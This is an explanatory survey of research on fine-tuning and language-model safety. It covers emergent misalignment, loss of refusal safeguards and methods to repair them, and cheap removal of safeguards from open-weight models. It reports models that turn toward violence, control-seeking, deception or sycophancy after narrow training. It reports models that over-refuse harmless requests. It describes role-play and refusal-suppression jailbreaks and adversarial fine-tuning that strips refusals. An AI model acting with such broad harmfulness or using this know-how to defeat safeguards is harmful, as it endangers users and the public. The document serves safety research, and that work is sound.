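In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to control for damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Each copy then completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times. One opening was about what the writer would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on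 insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it was statistically significant in both training runs for only 2 of the 12 open models. It was significant in one run for three more, and in neither run for the other seven. The table lists the five open models with any significant effect. The drop is the difference between the average alignment scores of the secure and insecure versions, which are on a scale from 0 to 10.

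| Model | Parameters | Drop, first run | Drop, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The consistent and inconsistent cases differ only slightly. In their non-significant runs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama 3.1 70B dropped by about as much as Qwen3-235B did in its first significant run. With only two runs per model, "2 of 12" is a rough count.

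Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect, but the type of data may matter at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, in which insecure code caused no emergent misalignment but bad medical advice caused it at a rate of about 42%. The replication's low count for insecure code is therefore weak evidence of how often other harmful data would have the same effect.

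### Stopping before the change spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training to see when the effect appeared. In the seven runs with a significant effect, the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task after 8 of about 40 updates, with no measurable spread. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The other two kept 75% and 87%.

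Outsiders can't save GPT-4o partway through training, but lowering the learning rate to 3% of the original removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the task performance. This suggests that developers training a narrow behaviour should stop once the model reaches the target, instead of continuing until the training loss stops falling.

Early stopping may sometimes hide the spread rather than prevent it. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. Under Schreiber and Goldstein's adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not behave noticeably worse than its secure counterpart. On medical data, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

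### Why a broad rule can be easier to learn

Examples of bad financial advice fit at least two rules equally well. One is to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise, and the other is to give harmful answers to everyone. The first rule may require a more complicated change to the model because it has to be limited to finance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability.

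Zhang's team tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. In most runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

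This seems to conflict with the early-stopping results, where models learned the task before they showed any broad effect. If the broad rule were always easier to learn, it should have appeared first. The studies used different data and models, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured learning differently. A model can score high on writing insecure code while its loss is still falling, and the broad effect may come mainly from that later training. Neither study tested this directly.

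The same argument helps explain over-refusal. If every prompt about explosions in a dataset is paired with a refusal, then refusing anything that mentions explosions fits the data as well as recognising harmful intent, and is easier to learn. The broad rule fits less well if the dataset also includes helpful answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Emergent misalignment datasets contain no such counterexamples, and the only ones in the harassment data from the emergent alignment experiment were ordinary helpful requests.

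Domingues and colleagues describe two other possible explanations. In one, fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character, or persona, that the model learned from its pretraining text. In the other, the model responds to the intent that the training data implies. Del Pinal's questionnaire results fit the persona explanation well, since models took on the ethical outlook behind their refusals. Hunter's results fit it less well, because SFT and reinforcement learning for the same trait should have strengthened much the same character, but their spillover was only moderately similar, with a correlation of 0.42.

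### The same score for different faults

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. To distinguish between them, Domingues and colleagues built a 3,202-item test covering eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.

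Three precautions help isolate true spread:

- The test drops any item from the same subject area as the training data. Bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice doesn't count.
- For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers.
- Separate scores for ability, coherence and refusal show whether the model has simply become less capable or less willing to answer.

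The models trained on good answers showed almost no misalignment, so most of the effect came from the content of the harmful answers rather than from the prompts or the act of fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could still misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar contrast between models trained on insecure code, which tended to seek control or violate privacy, and models trained on incorrect advice, which gave harmful recommendations.

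A developer training a safeguard can't rely on an unchanged average, because a rise in sycophancy could cancel a fall in toxic content. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences between two profiles could be due to chance.

### Evidence from Anthropic's models

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared different kinds of training on more capable models, all older versions of Claude. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

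Training that looked less like the test generalised further. When the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Such material shows why a choice is right as well as which choice to make. This agrees with the Mistral experiment, where the reasons given in a refusal affected the model's answers on other subjects.

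Direct training's failure to carry over to the audits does not necessarily conflict with the emergent alignment result. In that experiment, Mistral started with no safety training and was tested only on whether it refused. Many kinds of harmful request can trigger the same refusal, so a few hundred examples from one category could affect the others. Claude had already learned to refuse plainly harmful requests, but still had to learn how to act in unusual situations. These may share less with the training examples and have no single response that is always right.

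### Predicting what will spread

How similarly a model represents two prompts before training can help predict whether a change will spread between them. Zhang and colleagues compared activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, and found that the more the two overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly they shifted during it. The original model's activations also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model behaved on different test questions. A model can therefore represent two topics similarly even if they look unrelated to a person, or differently even if they look related.

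These relationships are hard to predict from meaning alone. Hunter's team had Claude Opus 5.5 predict spillover from known correlations between human personality traits, such as the link between narcissism and a desire for power. The predictions correlated at only 0.32 with the measured results. The predictions for cooperation were in the wrong direction because they relied on the tendency of cooperative people to be kind. When Claude could use any reasoning, the correlation was about 0.35.

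Direct experiments predicted spillover better. The spillover from SFT in one model correlated at 0.71 with the spillover from the same training in the other models. Putting the desired trait into the system prompt and measuring the other traits gave a correlation of 0.58. A developer can therefore get a rough forecast without training by instructing the existing model to behave as intended and running the full set of safety tests. The forecast will miss some effects, so the trained model needs the same tests, including those for behaviour the training was not meant to change.

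## How later fine-tuning weakens a trained safeguard, and how it is repaired

Spillover can also weaken a safeguard. A finished model that is fine-tuned on translation or arithmetic may refuse fewer harmful requests afterward, even if none of the new data concerns safety. The drop varies enormously between models and training settings, and a little further training often reverses it.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

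The SFT loss depends only on the answers in the new dataset. If none of them are refusals, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing, so it does nothing to preserve that behaviour. The examples also make refusals less likely, because nearly every answer in an ordinary instruction dataset starts by doing what the user asked. Training on these answers makes such openings more probable, and a model's opening words largely determine whether it refuses.

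Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new answers or the training process itself makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two public instruction collections, then repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers reduced safety much less. For one collection, the first pass even made the model safer.

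Simple mathematics helps to explain this. When a model samples each answer y with its own probability p(y), the training gradients average out to zero:

Σ p(y) × ∇ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the sum covers all possible answers. At first, such training does not push the model consistently in any direction, but training on answers from another source does, which can make refusal less likely.

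How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three assistants on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and translation. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the loss of safety much larger in all three models. It also usually improved performance on the task, so a developer who tests only the task has a reason to choose the more damaging setting.

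### How much of a DPO safeguard survives

Guan and colleagues measured this with the three assistants they had trained by DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs. They used LoRA to fine-tune these models and the untreated originals on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples for one epoch. This took about 313 updates, several times as many as the DPO run. The table shows average attack success before and after this fine-tuning.

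| Test prompts | Untreated models | DPO-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 41.1% → 73.5% | 2.7% → 43.6% |
| Refusal-suppression attack | 28.8% → 39.4% | 1.7% → 14.9% |
| Plainly worded requests | 2.8% → 7.6% | 0.4% → 3.6% |

The attacker asks the model to play a character who will answer anything (the role-play attack) or forbids the usual wording of a refusal (the refusal-suppression attack).

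The share of the DPO gain that survived later fine-tuning depends on the baseline. If someone was going to fine-tune the model anyway, the fair baseline is the untreated models after the same fine-tuning. Against that baseline, 78% of the gain survived under role-play and 90% under refusal suppression, while the gap on plain requests widened from 2.4 to 4.0 points. To see whether the model is still safer than it was before DPO, a developer would compare it with the original untreated models. By that comparison, about half the gain survived under refusal suppression and none under role-play or on plain requests.

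Models also varied widely around these averages. Under role-play, the DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B still helped with only 2.9% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning, whereas Qwen2.5 1.5B helped with 41.0% and Qwen2.5 14B with 86.9%. Without DPO, the 14B model's rate rose from 23.3% to 96.2%, so the instruction data made this model highly vulnerable to role-play whether or not it had been trained with DPO.

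Fine-tuning also removed some unwanted caution. Average over-refusal in the DPO-trained models fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, mostly because the smallest model's rate fell from 69.2% to 32.4%. Part of the safety lost in fine-tuning had probably come from a general reluctance to answer.

### Different scores from the same recipe

Guan's persistence results come from single training runs. Fraser and colleagues examined how much such results can vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on each of their two collections, using five random seeds, which control random choices such as the order of the examples. They saved each model after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs on self-written answers, they tested 150 saved versions on 440 harmful requests.

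In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another. Every version answered the same 440 test prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. When a single model sampled its answers, repeated tests also gave different scores, and these scores varied more after fine-tuning than before.

Fine-tuning on the original answers still made the models more harmful in every combination. A single run is therefore enough to show a large loss of safety, such as the 41-point rise under role-play, but not a difference of a few points between two settings or two repairs. Establishing a difference that small requires running several seeds and reporting the spread in their results.

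### The step that fails

*When Safety Routing Breaks* traces the failure to the last layers of the model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The trained models complied with none of the harmful test prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned these models and the released versions on harmless instructions. The table gives attack success after this fine-tuning, averaged over two runs.

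| Model and added safety examples | All weights, 100 harmless examples | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The sharp loss of refusals after 100 examples came from updating all the model's weights. This also lowered the released Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 69% to 55%, so the damage wasn't limited to refusals. LoRA prevented most of the early loss of refusals, but it protected them less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Using about forty times as many safety examples made Llama's refusals more durable, but Qwen's only slightly so.

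An older explanation is that a few unusual examples, whose gradients conflict with safety, weaken the safeguard. Choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict reduced attack success from 83% to 54% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples. But more than half the attacks still succeeded, so such conflict can't be the whole cause.

The researchers propose that the model still recognises harm but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they applied the output matrix to the activations at each layer and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

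They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. A high figure is expected there, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so the copy almost determines the next word. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying those activations restored less, so the fine-tuned model's later layers must have handled the same information differently.

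Other evidence for the account is weaker. Forcing answers to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, without further training. But Qi and colleagues got a similar result from base models, which had no safety training to preserve. The paper also reports that refusals became 11 times as sensitive to small changes in one of the final layer's matrices. This measure tends to rise whenever refusals become less probable, so the increase may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

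### Publicly shared models

People who download a fine-tuned model rarely know exactly how it was trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares public models derived from Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B with the official assistants on 15 sets of test prompts. The table shows the average change in points, with negative numbers meaning worse scores.

| Behaviour | Eight Llama models | Four Qwen models |
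|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Safety on cyberattack requests | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

On average, these models lost more ability than safety, and the main problem in the Qwen group was refusing harmless requests. One Qwen model adapted to call software functions scored 18.5 points higher on safety but 29.7 points lower on harmless requests. A Qwen coding model scored 13.5 points lower on safety.

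The Llama averages depend heavily on two models. One is Meta's base model, which Han and Takahashi included even though it precedes the assistant. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points on harmful requests and 0.6 on cyberattack requests. Without the next-worst model as well, the average loss on harmful requests is 1.3 points. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it includes models that people had deliberately made unsafe, so it shows that results differ widely between fine-tuned models but not how much safety a typical one loses.

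### Mixing safety examples into the new data

The simplest precaution is to include some refusals in the new dataset. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the most useful safety examples by adding between 50 and 1,000 from Bianchi's collection to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe but compliant answers or replies to harmless requests, so one of their methods uses only those refusals, balanced across kinds of harm. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4.

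| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. The 150 balanced refusals did about as well as 200 random examples would have, judging by the trend, but with 500 examples careful selection had almost no advantage. Over-refusal rose as the number of examples grew.

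The abstract reports that harmfulness fell by up to 41% with 0.05% more data. The 0.05% appears to be a mistake, since 0.05% of 20,000 examples is 10, fewer than any run used. The 41% reduction matches a score of 1.39, which came from a single run of another selection method with 100 extra examples, or 0.5%. That method scored slightly worse with 150.

Pham and colleagues list their main model as Llama 2 7B, not its chat version, so these figures may mostly describe teaching a model to refuse rather than preserving refusals it had already learned. They also repeated the comparison on chat models. With 100 examples, Llama 3's chat version had a harmfulness score of 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random choice. For Qwen2.5's, the scores were 0.97 and 1.09.

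DataRx, the selection method that Zhang and colleagues developed alongside their tests of learning rates, looks for examples of what the model itself lacks. It first averages the model's activations for 100 refusals of harmful requests and for 100 harmful answers. For any prompt and answer d, the refusal score is

R(d) = average over layers of [cos(h, r) − cos(h, c)]

where h is the activation for d at a given layer, r and c are the average activations for refusals and harmful answers, and cos measures how closely two activations align. The model then answers each candidate prompt. DataRx ranks the candidates by R for the safe answer in the dataset minus R for the model's own answer. A prompt that the model already refuses gets a low rank because its safe answer adds little.

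The researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. The table shows attack success averaged over the seven tasks. BeaverTails and Aegis are publicly available safety datasets.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
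| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding none, which the researchers suspect is due to noise in the collection. Much of DataRx's advantage over random selection comes from using only refusals, as the balanced method also does, but its ranking of examples helps further. For Llama and Mistral, the choice of collection mattered more than the method of selecting examples, since random examples from Aegis worked better than DataRx's selections from BeaverTails.

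Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points. The main side effect was again over-refusal, which tended to rise as attack success fell. Selection also takes some computation, because the model has to answer every candidate prompt before training starts.

### Constraining the words that carry refusal

A developer can also protect refusal by changing the training loss. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant with its base model on harmful requests and identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

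Their method, PACT, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L(task) + 3 × L(safety)

L(safety) is a KL divergence that grows as the model's relative probabilities for the 50 tokens move away from those of a frozen copy of the original assistant. The probabilities of other tokens can still change. If the new data contains a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, that context can make the frozen copy less likely to refuse too. PACT therefore mixes in the copy's predictions when it is given only the answer so far, without the request.

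Most of the tests used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. After Qwen2.5 7B learned to sort news stories from such data, attack success on one collection rose from 7.0% to 95.0% with ordinary training and to 13.5% with PACT. When the task was mathematics, attack success with PACT was higher, at 29.5%.

PACT helped much less when all the fine-tuning data was harmless. In the one such test, ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success only from 7.0% to 8.0%. With PACT it was 6.0%, but accuracy at sorting news was 88.6% instead of 90.9%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. PACT also adds computation because the frozen copy has to process each example twice. The tests did not measure over-refusal.

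### Restoring safety with a single example

Developers can also repair a safeguard after fine-tuning has weakened it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that training on one safety example fully restored the safety of five fine-tuned models within a few passes, without reducing their usefulness. All five had been safety-trained before the fine-tuning. The repair worked regardless of how many harmful examples the fine-tuning had used, and also when those examples were mixed with ordinary tasks.

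The explanation in *Safety at One Shot* is that the safety gradient has low rank. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and s gives its strength. In a low-rank gradient, a few terms make up nearly all of the gradient. If refusing a burglary request and refusing a fraud request both depend on the same few terms, one example can push the weights in much the same direction as thousands would. The sharing is essential. Each token adds at most one term, so the gradient from one short example has limited rank whether or not other examples share its terms.

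*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers some independent support. By its measure, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity of refusals to weight changes, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Its repairs needed nearly as little data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. General ability mostly held steady, but one repaired model lost more than 10 points on a reading test.

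Such small repairs are weak evidence of how much training it takes to install refusal. The damaged models had already learned to refuse, so the repair only had to make refusal more likely than compliance again. The repair also aims only to restore the model's earlier level of safety. To learn whether one example can install refusal, researchers would have to train a base model on that example and test it on a wide range of harmful and harmless prompts.

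### Patching and monitoring without retraining

Han and Takahashi designed a repair for people who download a model but don't want to train it. It takes the average difference between the official assistant's activations for harmful and harmless prompts as a safety direction v. It then adds a small change to selected weight matrices in the downloaded model:

ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

With λ at 0.2, the setting for small models, this amplifies the component of each matrix's output along v by 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on an older data-centre GPU, and the same patch works on other models derived from that assistant. Han and Takahashi report that the patch raised the Llama models' safety by about 8.5 points on average, with little effect on over-refusal or general ability. In the Qwen models, safety gains came with sharper losses elsewhere.

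A company that runs a model for users can check the model's answers instead of changing its weights. Guan and colleagues used a probe to detect harmful answers and replaced them with refusals. For the fine-tuned 14B model, the average success rate of the two attacks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. In this experiment, the probe used the activations of a separate 32B model, which had to process every answer.

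### When each repair acts and who applies it

| Repair | When it acts | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Added safety examples | During later fine-tuning | Whoever prepares the data |
| PACT | During later fine-tuning | Whoever controls the training program |
| One or a few safety examples | After fine-tuning | Anyone able to train the model |
| Safety direction patch | When loading the model | Anyone able to change its weights |
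| Blocking harmful answers | While the model is in use | Whoever runs the service |

A company that sells fine-tuning through its own service can use all of these methods even if the customer does nothing, because it controls the training program, keeps the original model for comparison and sees the fine-tuned model's answers. If someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy, the developer can supply safety data or a patch, but that person has to apply it.

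Adding safety examples during fine-tuning is the natural choice for a developer who plans ahead, since it needs no separate training stage. Restoring safety afterwards suits someone who receives a finished model without its training data. This repair has to come last, because further fine-tuning can undo it. The model then needs to be retested for task performance, responses to harmful requests and over-refusal, since the repair can affect all three.

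## What cheap training and cheap removal mean for open-weight models

A repair works only if the person who controls the model wants it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer loses control of a copy once someone downloads it. If the developer spends a few dollars training the model to refuse harmful requests, whoever downloads it can then train it to comply for a similar amount.

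*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Other users weaken refusal by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning, and may welcome a repair.

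### How little it took to remove refusal

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises the best-known measurement, a 2023 experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat comply with most harmful prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Fraser and colleagues list similar early results. One team removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and another reduced the refusal rate of Llama 2 and Mixtral models on unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

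Those models are long out of date, so the counts don't show how many examples a current model would need. But Casper and colleagues conclude from later studies that dozens of updates on harmful data have consistently been enough to undo ordinary safety fine-tuning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government published in February, also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but they can't delete copies people have already saved.

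### Losing a refusal is not gaining an ability

After training on ten examples, the 2023 models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples didn't cover, such as requests for malware. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model to program, so the models already had the knowledge, and the training only stopped them from refusing. A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge won't gain it by losing its refusals. It will answer, but the answer will be wrong or useless.

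Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured willingness and ability separately. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they trained one private version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The first version refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its general ability.

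Removing refusals made a large difference in biology, where the original model had refused many of the questions on one test, but none in cybersecurity, where it had never refused the test tasks. Specialised cybersecurity training raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. No version of the model completed an attack on a simulated computer network without hints. The model failed mostly because it planned poorly and managed its time badly, which removing refusals could not fix.

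### Testing the worst version before release

Developers of open-weight models have often measured safety by how often the released version refuses. Refusal rates help predict what ordinary users will see, but they are of little use for predicting what a determined user could do. On one of the biology tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

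Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They compared their modified models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

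| Test area | Modified gpt-oss-120b compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse on every test |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

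The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss-120b was ahead of other open models, because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training. But it may understate the worst case for gpt-oss-120b itself, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might find a better method. OpenAI built the model, ran most of the tests and decided to release it, although SecureBio's results provide some outside evidence.

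A favourable result also applies only to the model tested. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level. A new release therefore needs its own worst-case test, but such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Refusal training is still worthwhile for a model that passes. It protects people who use the model as released, and it stops those who lack the skill or motivation to remove it. But a developer deciding whether to publish the weights should assume that someone will remove the refusals.

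### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive later fine-tuning. Since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, the realistic goal is to make removal so expensive that few people attempt it. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

Results so far fall well short of this. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best have held for only several hundred updates when other researchers attacked them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that two prominent defences of this kind were weak.

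Like refusal training, these defences leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to find a way to reach it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats before pretraining. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of pretraining, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. Filtering with both the keyword list and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

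The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

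On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about the same as that of a model trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted up to 10,000 updates of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the post-training defences.

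However, this protection is still cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing time. The retraining used only about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. The estimate may be somewhat low, because they assume that the longest run O'Brien and colleagues tried would restore all the missing knowledge.

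Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on models that learn patterns in protein sequences instead of human language. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins but had little effect on their other abilities. The effect was greater in larger models. Further training restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. This training took about 0.2% to 0.4% as much computation as pretraining, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

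| Safeguard | Further training reported | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples | Under $0.20 |
| Best post-training defences | Several hundred updates | Not reported |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 updates | Under $100 |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | 0.2–0.4% of pretraining computation | $47–$79 |

The rows come from different models and kinds of harm, so they give only a rough comparison. Filtering seems to raise the cost of removal by a large factor, but only from almost nothing to an amount most people could afford.

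The main obstacle for an attacker may be obtaining data. An attacker needs only a few examples of compliance to bring back a refused answer, and those don't have to contain the dangerous knowledge, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data requires finding it somewhere else. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public biology questions and related materials cost over $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Nobody has yet measured how much of that material an attacker would need, so it is unclear how much protection this obstacle provides.

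### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. The researchers reply that a person could use the same tool without the model, which would limit how much the model adds. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many sources better than its user can.

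Incomplete filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A fact that appears in many documents will usually remain in the data after half of them are removed. A model might also infer a missing fact from the remaining ones, as small models did when Li and colleagues taught them about invented compounds.

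Filtering is also a poor way to make a model refuse. Other researchers who filtered out toxic and harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, don't depend on precise facts from a small share of the documents, as technical knowledge does.

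Refusal also builds on what a model already knows about harm, so removing descriptions of harm could make harmful requests harder to recognise.

Some knowledge that could be misused is too useful to filter out of training data. For example, finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering.

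### What a provider can still control

A company that keeps the weights private doesn't have to rely only on what it trained into the model.

| Action | Model available only through a provider | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen fine-tuning data | The provider can do it | Only the user can do it |
| Block harmful answers | The provider can do it | The user can switch the filter off |
| Detect misuse and close accounts | The provider can do it | Nobody can do it centrally |
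| Withdraw a faulty version | The provider can do it | Saved copies remain |
| Study the weights | Only people the provider admits | Anyone can do it |

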